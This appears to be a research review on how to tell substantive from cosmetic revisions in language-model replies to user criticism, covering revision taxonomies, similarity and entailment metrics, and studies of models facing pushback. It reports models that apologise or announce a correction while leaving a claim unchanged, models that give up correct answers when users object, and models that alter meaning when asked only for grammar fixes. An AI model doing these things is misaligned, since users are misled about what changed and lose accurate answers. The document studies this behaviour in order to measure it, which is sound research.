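# Telling substantive from cosmetic revision when language models respond to criticism

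## What makes a revision substantive or cosmetic

When a user tells a language model that an answer is wrong, the model usually produces a second answer. The revision is substantive if it changes what the user complained about, and cosmetic if it changes only the words around it. The distinction matters to users, who may mistake a cosmetic revision for a correction, and to developers, because training can favour answers that merely look responsive.

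The smallest case has four turns. A user asks when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. The model answers, "The Treaty of Tordesillas was signed in 1492." The user correctly objects that the year was 1494, and the model writes a revised answer.

The third turn is the criticism, or pushback, a message that an answer is wrong or deficient. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model write simulated user complaints at three levels of detail, which gave the fix, only pointed to the problem, or said only that the answer was wrong. For the treaty, these would be "it was 1494", "check the date" and "that's wrong". A revision is substantive if it changes the criticised claim, the behaviour of the criticised program or the criticised step of reasoning. It is cosmetic if it changes wording, tone, layout or unrelated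 content but leaves the criticised matter unchanged.

Self-correction means a model revising its own answer. It is intrinsic when the model gets no outside information about whether the answer is wrong, for instance when a standard prompt asks it to look again after every answer, right or wrong. Otherwise the model has external feedback, such as a user's remark, a failed test or a grader's verdict. The grader is often an LLM judge, a large language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. In training on human preferences, people also choose between pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. If an apologetic tone or a tidier layout raises those scores, a cosmetic revision can be mistaken for a good one.

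### From student essays to edit intentions

The distinction comes from research on how students write. *Revision* (Guislain, 1988), a review of the early work, reports that American writing instruction long treated revising as copy-editing. In the 1970s researchers began to look at what students changed. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme, sorted the revisions of nine-, thirteen- and seventeen-year-olds into nine categories, from "cosmetic" ones that affected legibility to "holistic" ones that departed radically from the first approach. Guislain objected that the categories overlapped, left gaps and followed no consistent criterion.

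In 1981, Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte classified revisions by whether they change the information in a text. Surface changes, in the definition that Guislain quotes, "do not bring new information to a text or remove old information". They include paraphrase as well as formal changes such as spelling, tense and punctuation. Text-base changes add or delete content. Faigley and Witte divided these into macrostructure changes, which would alter a summary of the text, and microstructure changes, which would not.

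Their scheme lists the same six operations (addition, deletion, substitution, permutation, distribution and consolidation) under paraphrase, microstructure and macrostructure, so the operation alone doesn't determine the category. For example, a writer can add a sentence that only repeats an earlier point, or substitute one word and reverse the argument.

The early studies also gave little support to the idea that more revising is better revising. Faigley and Witte compared six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes, but the experts made fewer changes than the advanced students. In 1980, Lillian Bridwell had a hundred twelfth-graders revise an essay, and the ratings of the most heavily revised papers ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom.

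Zhang and Litman (2015), in *Annotation and Classification of Argumentative Writing Revisions*, kept the two-way split and refined it into eight purposes. Surface revisions cover organisation, grammar and spelling, and word usage, while text-based revisions cover claims, reasoning, rebuttals, evidence and general content. They labelled 1,262 sentence revisions in essays on Dante's *Inferno* by 47 high-school students and tested which kinds were associated with a higher second-draft score, controlling for the first-draft score. The correlation was 0.55 for the number of text-based revisions and 0.14 for surface revisions, the latter too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. These correlations come from a single assignment, but they suggest that the distinction between surface and text-based revisions reflects something graders care about.

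Under that scheme, every added or deleted sentence counts as text-based, and only modified sentences can count as surface changes. This is reasonable for essays, where a new sentence usually brings something new. It is awkward for conversations with a model, because a reply can open with a new sentence of thanks or apology that adds nothing about the subject.

Later researchers sorted edits by intention, or the goal behind the edit. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys this work and gives a simplified scheme typical of it, in which fluency and formatting edits preserve meaning, while elaboration, verification (which includes correcting factual errors) and simplification change it. Researchers usually adapt an earlier taxonomy, merging, splitting or renaming its categories to suit Wikipedia, news headlines or scientific papers. Many of these taxonomies derive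 from Faigley and Witte's.

Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut (2025), in *UNIT*, found 24 taxonomies of edits with 232 categories in total. Only 58.6% of the categories had both a definition and an example. "Copy-editing" in one taxonomy overlaps with four categories in others, including punctuation and changes in point of view. Lan and colleagues merged the 24 taxonomies into one and had three trained annotators apply it to two sets of edits. The annotators' agreement was 0.40 and 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two earlier taxonomies tested for comparison scored 0.37 and 0.29.

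Even when agreement is this low, people may still be able to tell substance from surface to some extent. In *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022) collected labels for 4,018 edits to Wikipedia articles, news stories and abstracts of scientific papers. About 22% of the edits changed the meaning, and the largest class, clarity edits, made up 40%. Agreement was 0.36 at first and rose to 0.50 after linguists relabelled the edits on which crowd workers had produced no majority. Of the 393 edits labelled as improving coherence, 312 lacked a consensus, and the dissenting annotators mostly called them clarity edits. When annotators disagreed about clarity edits, the dissenters often chose coherence or style. All three categories preserve meaning, so a good part of the disagreement was about which kind of surface edit an annotator was looking at.

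The line between changing meaning and preserving it is still unclear in places. Du and colleagues classify making a text more concise as a clarity edit, which preserves meaning, but in the scheme in the survey by Lan and colleagues, removing redundancy counts as a change of meaning. Du and colleagues also trained a classifier on their labels, using a model that is small by present standards, and it was right in only 44% of the cases where it predicted a change of meaning.

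To apply the distinction to language models, we drop intention, because what matters to the user is how the edit affects the claim. We also judge the change relative to the criticism. Suppose a user objects to the date a model gives for a treaty, and the model keeps 1492 but adds a sentence about where the treaty drew its dividing line. Faigley and Witte would count this as a text-base change because it adds information, but it is cosmetic as a response to the objection.

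### Four replies to one criticism

Suppose a model has written that the Treaty of Tordesillas was signed in 1492, and the user says the year was 1494. The model could reply "The Treaty of Tordesillas was signed in 1494", which changes a single digit. It could rewrite the whole sentence but keep the wrong year: "Spain and Portugal settled their rival claims to newly found lands in 1492, when they concluded the Treaty of Tordesillas." It could apologise and repeat the error: "You are right, I apologise. The Treaty of Tordesillas was signed in 1492." Or it could give a vaguer date: "The Treaty of Tordesillas was signed in the early 1490s."

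| | Claim about the date changed | Claim about the date unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Little of the criticised sentence changed** | One digit corrected to 1494; "in the early 1490s" (?) | Apology, then the same sentence with 1492 |
| **Most of the criticised sentence changed** | None of the four (a rewrite giving 1494 would go here) | Full rewrite that keeps 1492 |

The rows are based on the criticised sentence because counting edits across the whole reply would be misleading. A common measure is the edit-distance ratio, the number of character or token edits between two versions divided by their combined length. Correcting the digit takes one edit over 90 characters, a ratio of about 0.01. Adding the apology corrects nothing, but it inserts 28 characters, so its ratio is 28 over 118, or about 0.24, which is about twenty times larger.

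*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of replies to users who disagree, reports that an apology works mainly as social repair and does not reliably show that the claim has changed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave their human annotators the label "Superficial Fix" for replies that acknowledge the feedback in words but leave the content the same or fail to achieve what the user asked.

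The vague reply is harder to classify, so it carries a question mark. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. "Signed in 1492" entails "signed in the early 1490s", but not the reverse, so the two sentences differ in meaning. Faigley and Witte's criterion gives the same result, since the reply has deleted information. Yet someone who still believed the old date of 1492 could honestly write the new sentence, and so could someone who had accepted 1494, if 1494 counts as "early". It seems best to call the reply substantive, because it no longer contains the criticised claim, and to consider separately whether it answers the user.

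### Three questions about a revision

People judging whether a model "really" revised its answer tend to merge three questions: whether the criticised content changed, whether the change addressed the criticism, and whether the model should have changed it.

A revision can change a claim without fixing the specific fault named in the criticism. A reply of "1493", for example, changes the date, but the new date is still wrong. Whether the fault is gone is usually called issue resolution, and it can come in degrees. The grading scale that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used has a middle score for revisions that address part of the feedback but miss key parts, and "the early 1490s" would probably get that score.

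*Seq@K* (2026), which tests models over several rounds of feedback, contains a case where each revision added new information but left the fault in place. The feedback was that the model had answered an off-topic question it should have declined. In each later attempt, the model still argued that AI does not make painting irrelevant, and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. In another case, the model kept rewording a refusal but still justified it by the user's netball team.

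Meeting the criticism does not guarantee a better answer either. In *Seq@K*, many revisions that satisfied every piece of feedback still failed the task because of a regression, meaning they broke a criterion that the previous attempt had passed. For example, a reply might correct the treaty's date to 1494 but replace Portugal with France as a signatory.

Whether a model was right to revise depends on the criticism as well as on the reply. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) points out that when feedback may be unreliable, we can't tell whether a poor revision is due to the feedback or to the model's response to it. The study removes this doubt by using constraints that a program can check and reporting every remaining violation to the model. Feedback from a user is not guaranteed to be accurate or complete.

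When criticism concerns only style or grammar, the revision should be cosmetic, but models' revisions are not always so limited. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, along with experts' feedback, and in one condition asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the perks of such cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's version said "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", reversing the comparison. The researchers also found that the models' edits changed the essays more than the students' own revisions had, as measured by the distance between numerical representations of the texts. Those distances may reflect style as well as meaning, so the reversed sentence is clearer evidence of a change in meaning.

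The criticism can also be mistaken. In a version of the treaty example with the dates swapped, the model first answers 1494, the user insists on 1492, and the model complies. This revision is substantive, but it replaces a true statement with a false one. Giving up a correct answer because the user objects, without new evidence, is capitulation. The better reply keeps 1494, perhaps with gentler wording or a reason, but a test that rewarded substantive changes regardless of accuracy would mark it down.

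Two rates measure the good and bad changes separately. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Early self-correction studies usually compared accuracy before and after revision, which measures only the combined effect of the two rates. That effect depends heavily on how good the first answers were. If 90 out of 100 first answers are right, a damage rate of 10% makes nine of them wrong. Only ten answers were wrong to begin with, so the repair rate has to reach 90% to keep accuracy from falling.

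## Comparing the draft and the revision as texts

The easiest way to check a revision is to measure how much it differs from the draft. The measures range from counting characters to comparing individual claims. The simpler ones are fast and repeatable but mostly detect changes in wording. The more complex ones come closer to measuring changes in meaning, but they depend on a model's judgment, which can be wrong.

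### Counting edits and shared words

The edit-distance ratio usually counts edits by the Levenshtein distance d, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns text A into text B:

edit-distance ratio = d(A, B) / (|A| + |B|)

Identical texts score 0. Two texts of equal length score at most 0.5, because replacing every character in one takes only half as many edits as there are characters in both texts combined.

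Correcting 1492 to 1494 in the treaty sentence takes one edit over 90 characters, a ratio of about 0.011. The paraphrase "The Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1492." keeps the error but takes 11 edits over 87 characters, a ratio of 0.13. The long rewrite about Spain and Portugal's rival claims also keeps 1492. It has 122 characters against the draft's 45, so it needs at least 77 insertions. Its ratio is therefore at least 77/167, or 0.46, which is more than forty times the ratio of the correction.

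*MindCopilot* (2026), a paper on writing shared between people and models, gives a similar example from science. Replacing a temperature of 273 K with 298 K alters a fact but changes only two characters.

The ratio is still useful as a first filter. A score of exactly 0 means the model returned the same text, and a score near 0 on a long answer means a reader has few changes to inspect. Researchers who train models to correct themselves use it to find second attempts that barely differ from the first.

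Word overlap compares the sets of words in the two texts, ignoring spelling and position. The Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that both texts contain, divided by the number that either contains. The corrected treaty sentence shares seven of nine words with the draft and scores 0.78. The "dates from 1492" version shares five of ten and scores 0.50, so again the paraphrase looks like the bigger change. Since a set has no order, "the snake bites the tiger" and "the tiger bites the snake" score 1. Measures such as ROUGE, from summarisation research, can count shared word sequences instead, which recovers some of the order but doesn't help much with small words that carry a lot of meaning. *MindCopilot* includes a case in which overlap of short word sequences missed a change in how strongly a sentence stated its claim.

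### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers, in such a way that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means the two texts' vectors point in the same direction. Paraphrases score much higher on this measure than on word counts, since "serpent" and "snake" have similar vectors. But a sentence and its negation can also score high, because they are about the same thing.

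In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) measured how often embedding models miss a change in meaning. They started from pairs of paraphrases, converted one sentence of each pair into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one element, and generated a new sentence from the result. They then tested whether 29 embedding models rated the original as more similar to its paraphrase or to the altered sentence. The altered sentence was rated at least as similar as the paraphrase in 31% of cases when it contained an antonym, 29% when it contained a negation and 21% when two participants had swapped roles. Removing a detail or substituting a more general word caused fewer errors, about 10% and 9%. Two annotators checked 200 of the generated pairs and agreed in almost every case that the meaning had changed.

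The models did much worse on the set of paraphrases that shared fewer words with the originals. This is a problem for checking revisions, because language models often reword an answer freely when they rewrite it.

Similarity measures do no better on long documents. Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, made superficial changes to papers, laws and news articles, such as typos and synonyms, and separately made changes of meaning, such as negations. A measure passed on a document if it scored the superficial version as most similar to the original, a summary as next and the version with changed meaning as least similar. The best measure, a similarity score based on Levenshtein distance, passed on one third of documents. The best embedding model passed on 32% and the worst on 1%. The test is severe, since a full document with altered facts has to score below a short summary, but it shows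 that using embeddings instead of counting character edits doesn't guarantee a better detector.

BERTScore compares texts by their tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model gives each token a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore pairs each token in the draft with the most similar token in the revision, and the average of these similarities is the recall R. Doing the same from the revision to the draft gives the precision P, and the usual score is 2PR/(P + R). Averaging makes small corrections hard to detect. If seven of the eight words in the treaty sentence match perfectly and "1494" matches "1492" at 0.9 (a made-up figure), the score is about 0.99.

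### How far models move an essay

These measures may miss small reversals, but they can describe how much a whole text has changed. In the essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues, the students had revised their own drafts in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Their revisions provide a human baseline for those by gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and Claude Haiku.

For vocabulary, they turned each draft into a distribution of word frequencies and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between drafts. With P and Q as the two distributions and M as their average, it is

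JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / M(w)]

and the sum runs over all words w. It is 0 when both drafts use every word equally often. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When the prompt asked for a general revision, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and it was the model that shifted meaning least. Gpt-5-mini reached nearly three times the human level.

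The drafts' meaning was compared by plotting their embeddings on a two-dimensional map. Students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved essays farther, and nearly all in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essay. The result was the same with and without the expert's comments.

The study also reports large changes under a prompt for "minimal" edits. With expert comments, vocabulary divergence averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 across the three models. However, the prompt in the appendix tells the model to rewrite the essay and "keep to a similar word count", which isn't a request for few edits. The grammar condition is a fairer test of restraint. Without expert comments, the average shift in one set of embeddings was only 0.010 to 0.013 in that condition. With the comments, it roughly tripled, to 0.033 for gemini-2.5-flash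 and 0.042 for gpt-5-mini. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so the models may have acted on them despite the instruction to fix only grammar.

Some of the change between draft and revision is probably stylistic. In the "minimal" condition with expert comments, the models used 31 to 56% fewer pronouns and 40 to 87% more adjectives, while students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

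### Two-way entailment and the LexFlip test

Entailment gets at the question more directly. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. Running it in both directions and keeping the lower probability gives a score for sameness of meaning:

E(A, B) = min[ p(A entails B), p(B entails A) ]

The two directions also fail for different reasons. The draft doesn't entail the revision when the revision adds a claim, and the revision doesn't entail the draft when it drops one. Changing 1492 to 1494 should make entailment fail in both directions. The long rewrite about rival claims fails only from draft to revision, because the draft never mentioned Spain or Portugal, but the score uses the lower of the two probabilities, so the rewrite scores low too. Two-way entailment therefore counts an addition as a difference even when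 the criticised error is intact.

The clearest comparison of entailment with the shallower measures comes from law. Baral (*LEXFLIP*, 2026) took sentences from two Quebec statutes on car insurance and road safety and gave each a minimal edit that changed its legal force. For example, replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may) turns a duty into a discretion. Other edits dropped a negation, multiplied an amount by ten, swapped "before" and "after", or exchanged the insurer and the insured. The 373 edited sentences kept nearly all their words, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.93 to the originals.

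Raw scores aren't comparable between measures, since one may never go below 0.7 and another may use the whole scale. Baral therefore computed what share of its own working range each measure spends on the edit. If s is the original sentence, s′ the edited one, u an unrelated sentence from the same statutes and m the measure, then

margin = [m(s, s) − m(s, s′)] / [m(s, s) − m(s, u)]

A measure that treats the edited sentence like an unrelated one gets 1, and a measure that doesn't react gets 0.

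| Measure | Identical pair | Edited pair | Unrelated pair | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE, the embedding model with the highest margin | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

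All seven embedding and BERTScore variants fell between 0.022 and 0.039, below plain word overlap. They still ranked the identical sentence above the edited one every time, while two-way entailment did so on 93.3% of items. Counting only correct rankings would therefore put the measures that hardly react to the edit ahead of two-way entailment.

A common sanity check would have led to the same mistake. It requires a measure to give the top score to a sentence paired with itself, often with a threshold of 99%. Every embedding and BERTScore variant met that threshold on all items. The entailment model gave identical sentences an average probability of only 0.78 and met the threshold on 1.3% of them, so the check would have excluded the measure that best tracked the change in the law. Baral advises reporting the check but not using it to exclude measures.

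The LLM judge's result depended heavily on its instructions. Its ten-point rubric deducted one point per legal error, so a reversed clause would lose only one point. With the same model, the margin was 0.421 under the rubric and 0.687 under a bare instruction. Some edits were difficult for almost every measure. Swapping insurer and insured produced an average margin of 0.035 across the 13 measures, compared with 0.333 for dropping a negation.

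Baral notes two reasons for caution about the 0.670. Negations and contrasts like must/may are common in the data used to train NLI models, so the model may be reacting to a familiar pattern. The test also has no paraphrase control, so it doesn't check whether the score stays the same when only the wording changes.

Entailment scores may not reliably distinguish substantive revisions from cosmetic ones. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) studied measures that score a summary against its source, including one based on entailment. It compared how the scores changed when a person corrected a factual error and when GPT-4 paraphrased or simplified the summary. The entailment-based measure was overly sensitive to the harmless edits, and some measures changed more for those than for real corrections. Appending an irrelevant sentence copied from the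 source often raised the score as much as fixing the error did. A prompted GPT-4o-mini performed best, although it sometimes relied on knowledge from its training instead of the source. Scoring a summary against its source isn't quite the same as comparing two drafts, but the results suggest treating a low entailment score as a reason to look closer rather than as proof that the claim changed.

### Comparing claim by claim

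All the measures so far give one number for a pair of texts, and in a long answer the number mixes the criticised claim with everything else. A claim-level comparison keeps them apart:

1. List the claims in the draft, each as a statement that could be true or false by itself. Replace pronouns with names, and keep hedges such as "may".
2. List the claims in the revision in the same way.
3. For each claim in the draft, find the claim or claims in the revision about the same point. Allow one claim to match several, and several to match one.
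4. Compare each match for entailment in both directions. If both hold, label the claim kept. Otherwise label it altered, and record whether the revision corrects, strengthens, weakens or denies it.
5. Label draft claims without a match dropped, and revision claims without a match added.

For the long treaty rewrite, this gives one kept claim (the treaty dates from 1492) and two added ones (Spain and Portugal made it, and it settled rival claims to new lands). The wrong date is in the "kept" row, where a reader can find it at once.

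A simpler method is to ask a model for a single label. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), on spoken descriptions of video, prompts a model to label each revision as a minor rewrite, expanded, shortened or a major rewrite. The model must judge information, not wording, so a complete rephrasing of the same facts counts as a minor rewrite. This avoids the problem with the edit-distance ratio, but a reply that added background and kept 1492 would just be labeled "expanded".

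*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 77 paragraphs from computer science papers with their revisions, claim by claim. One model listed the claims in each original paragraph, then marked each claim as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. When prompted only to polish, the six models tested weakened or limited 3 to 11% of the claims and retracted almost none. When prompted to address a reviewer's likely concerns, they weakened or limited 15 to 33%, and GPT-6-astra retracted 9.5%. The method can therefore distinguish a change of wording from a change of position, at least on average. Because it starts from the draft's claims, it can't find additions, so Liao and colleagues looked for those separately, sentence by sentence.

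Each step can introduce errors. Splitting a text into claims is partly arbitrary. "Spain and Portugal signed the treaty in 1492" could be one claim or two, and the choice changes the percentages computed afterwards. In the study by Liao and colleagues, the claim lists used for two analyses differed in 6 of the 77 paragraphs.

**Alignment** can pair claims that merely share a topic. *ProofDiff* (2026), a system for comparing mathematical proofs, guards against this by requiring a concrete shared element, such as an intermediate claim or a technique; proving the same result isn't enough. For prose, embeddings may be good enough. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) matched sentences in a draft and a final report by cosine similarity, and with a threshold of about 0.6 to 0.7 the results agreed with those from a language model. Embeddings are insensitive to small changes such as 1492 to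 1494, but this does less harm in alignment, where the two sentences should be matched. It becomes a problem only if the same score is also used to label the change as substantive or cosmetic.

A rewrite can easily drop a hedge. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings, and between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty. Instructions to preserve meaning and certainty and to invent nothing lowered the average only from 50.6% to 40.1%. To detect these shifts, they had a judge compare the two sentences in both orders, without knowing which was the original, and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. The judge agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual did, but people agreed with each other only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect).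 For whole documents, Belem and colleagues added an alignment step that they have not yet validated against human judgments.

**Omissions** can mean that the model conceded a point without saying so or that it just shortened the text. Liao and colleagues had models review and revise the same paragraph three times, and the share of claims dropped rose from 7–9% after one round to 24–30% after three. Of twelve dropped claims they read, about a third had been replaced by a statement that the evidence didn't support them or by a disclaimer of novelty, about half had disappeared in a general rewrite, and one or two were still there in other words.

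Together, these errors affect many labels. On 762 claims, a second run of the same model gave the same label 87% of the time, and two other models agreed with the first run on 81% and 73%. Most of the disagreements were about whether a claim had been weakened or retracted. Two human annotators were stricter than the models. They reviewed 46 claims that the model had marked as retracted, plus 12 others, and agreed on only 18 retractions. The number of retractions varied by coder, but every model used as a coder found the most in GPT-6-astra's rewrites.

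Even a perfect claim-level comparison would leave out the criticism. Suppose that the user has said the treaty dates from 1494, and compare four possible replies with the draft:

| Revision | Edit-distance ratio | Word overlap | Does entailment hold? | Label for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… was signed in 1494." | 0.011 | 0.78 | In neither direction | Altered |
| "… was signed in 1493." | 0.011 | 0.78 | In neither direction | Altered |
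| "… dates from 1492." | 0.13 | 0.50 | In both directions | Kept |
| Long rewrite with 1492 | At least 0.46 | 0.27 | Only from revision to draft | Kept |

The entailment column shows what a perfect NLI model would find. The claim labels correctly identify the last two replies as cosmetic. But the first two rows have the same labels, although one reply makes the change the user asked for and the other replaces one wrong year with another. Telling them apart requires the user's message as a third input and, if the user might be mistaken, a reliable source for the date.

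## Comparing what the reply says with what happens to the claim

A model's reply to criticism usually contains remarks as well as a new version of the answer. The model may apologise, praise the user's sharp eye or announce that it has corrected the mistake. A user may take this as a sign that the claim has changed, but "I have corrected the date" can be false, and someone has to look at the date to find out. It therefore makes sense to code such remarks separately from what happens to the claim. An apology may also fail to match what the model does next. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that tempts each player to defect although both do better by cooperating. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its opponent had exploited it, but then defected even when the opponent cooperated.

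### Four labels for one reply

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Riyadh Alnasser and colleagues give each reply four labels, plus a yes-or-no label for whether it explicitly apologizes. "Epistemic authority" here means the model's claim to know something or to be entitled to give advice.

| Layer | What the coder decides | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claim outcome | What happened to the original claim | Maintained, modified (softened), abandoned (dropped), replaced (another claim put in its place) |
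| Authority positioning | Who has the last word | Self (the model), transferred (an expert or outside source), user |
| Social strategy | How the reply handles the disagreement | Validated (apology, praise or agreement), neutral, resisted (open pushback) |
| Evidential support | What backs the reply up | Bare assertion, reasoning, appeal to authority in general, evidence from a named source |

The replies about the Treaty of Tordesillas show how the labels combine. The reply that apologises and repeats 1492 is labelled maintained, self, validated and bare. A reply that changes the date to "the early 1490s" is labelled modified, and one that changes it to "1494" is labelled replaced. A reply that withdrew the date and told the user to ask a historian would be labelled abandoned and transferred, because it changes the answer but the user still doesn't know the year.

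Two replies from the study show why one label isn't enough. Both models had correctly dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1989, and in both cases the user objected without saying why. One model apologised but left its claim unchanged: "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." The other modified its claim without apologising, writing that the wall didn't exactly "fall" but opened on 9 November 1989, and that people dismantled most of it over the following weeks and months.

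### What 14 models did when users objected

Alnasser and colleagues started from 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. Each model answered once, and the researchers then applied different challenges to that same answer, so that differences between the replies would come from the challenge. There were six kinds:

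- factual correction ("That's completely false")
- evidence ("That's baseless")
- competence ("Your reasoning is flawed")
- established knowledge ("That contradicts standard interpretations")
- role ("You're not qualified to advise on this")
- accountability ("That advice could cause real harm")

Each kind came in mild, medium and strong versions. Some kinds suit only some questions (role and accountability, for example, apply only to advice), which left 2,310 scenarios. Fourteen models replied to each, giving 32,340 replies. An LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled all the replies, including its own.

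The models maintained the claim in 65.0% of replies, modified it in 18.4%, abandoned it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5%. They validated the user in 85.1% of replies and openly resisted in only 2.3%. Tone, or social strategy, was a poor guide to the rest of the reply. Its association with claim outcome, authority and evidence was only 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 among those three.

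About a third of the replies (32.7%) contained an explicit apology. Of these, 58.7% maintained the claim, compared with 68.1% of the replies without an apology. An apology is therefore weak evidence that the claim changed. The share of replies with an apology rose from 22.5% for mildly worded challenges to 42.4% for strongly worded ones, without a corresponding rise in revision.

The averages hide large differences between models. Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 each kept their claims in more than 85% of their apologetic replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B kept theirs in fewer than half. GPT-5.2 abandoned 0.8% of its claims and DeepSeek 7B abandoned 40%, but across all 14 models the differences didn't correspond to model size or capability.

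How often a model maintains its position also depends on the kind of criticism. Compared with their own averages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 maintained its claim 22.8 percentage points more often when the user called a fact wrong, while DeepSeek 7B did so 25 points less often. GPT-5.2 maintained its advice 24.5 points less often than its average when the user said that it could cause harm. It abandoned so few claims overall that most of this drop probably came from softening its advice.

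Referrals to authority varied most with the type of question. Models referred the user to an expert or outside source in 28.3% of replies about advice, compared with 5.7% for facts and 3.0% for explanations. The share reached 57.3% for health advice and 49.4% for legal advice. In one case, a model suggested painkillers such as ibuprofen for frequent migraines, then dropped the suggestion when challenged and recommended seeing a doctor. The revision was substantive and perhaps prudent, but the model neither defended nor corrected its original advice.

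The labels don't show whether the model was right to keep its claim, so these percentages aren't error rates. The researchers applied template challenges to good and bad answers alike. In a separate check of the 980 first answers to factual questions, one LLM judge rated 95.5% correct and another rated 96.6% correct. Keeping a factual claim was therefore nearly always right, and the mistake in "My apologies for the error" was the apology. Explanations and advice have no comparable answer key.

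The same design limits what we can learn from the study about real corrections. Few of the factual answers needed correcting, and the challenges didn't offer an alternative answer. This may partly explain why replacement was so rare.

### How well coders agree

To test the scheme, two people independently labelled 100 of the replies. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two coders would get by luck. If p₀ is the share of items on which they agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each gave out labels at random but at their usual rates, then

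κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The coders agreed on which of the four claim outcomes applied in 69% of replies, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 33%, since (0.69 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) is 0.54. On apologies, they agreed on 97%. Chance agreement was higher, at about 67%, because a yes-or-no label leaves less room for disagreement, but kappa was still 0.91.

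Much of the disagreement about claims was over how much each claim had been revised. When Alnasser and colleagues merged "maintained" and "modified" into "keep", and "abandoned" and "replaced" into "drop", kappa rose to 0.67. Coders can usually tell whether a claim is still there, but find it much harder to judge whether an added "generally" or "in most cases" has changed it.

Merging the labels makes coding more reliable, but it does so by deciding the hard cases in advance. A reply that softens "signed in 1492" to "signed in the early 1490s" now counts as keeping the claim. The headline result, the share of replies in which models left the claim alone, is 65.0% if softening counts as a change and 83.4% if it doesn't.

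The LLM judge had the same difficulty. It matched a human coder on 70.9% of claim outcomes in a sample of 320 replies (a kappa of 0.52), and a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a lower kappa, 0.40. On the replies where both human coders had agreed, the main judge matched their label only 44.9% of the time, but 85.2% after the merge. The 44.9% is surprising because agreed cases should be the easy ones, and it suggests treating the 18.4% of modified claims as a rough estimate. The exact size of the gap between 58.7% and 68.1% is also uncertain because it depends on the line between maintained and modified.

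### Changing the tone and keeping the verdict

If tone and claim are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose top-ranked comment said the poster was in the wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra then rewrote the comments to be more receptive, which meant acknowledging the poster's view, stressing common ground, hedging and phrasing things positively while still disagreeing. A second model found that the verdict was unchanged in 97.9% of cases.

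The researchers then scored both versions on four existing indicators of "social sycophancy", or undue deference in manner: validating the user, giving advice indirectly, accepting the user's framing and being positive. The rewrites scored much higher, although they still said the poster was in the wrong. Almost every one counted as validating or as more positive than the original. Some of this increase is to be expected, because receptiveness and social sycophancy share some markers, but it means that a high score isn't evidence that the model has conceded the point.

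A social label such as "validating" also needs to specify who is being validated. In a pilot, the judge marked some comments as validating when they defended the poster's girlfriend or sister rather than the poster, so Isley and colleagues had to specify in the prompt whose feelings counted.

Two hundred participants compared originals with receptive versions and rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gain held among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong. For replies originally written by a model, the gain was only 0.13 points. Those replies were already more receptive, so they had less room to improve than the Reddit comments, some of which were plainly rude ("Grow up and be a damn parent").

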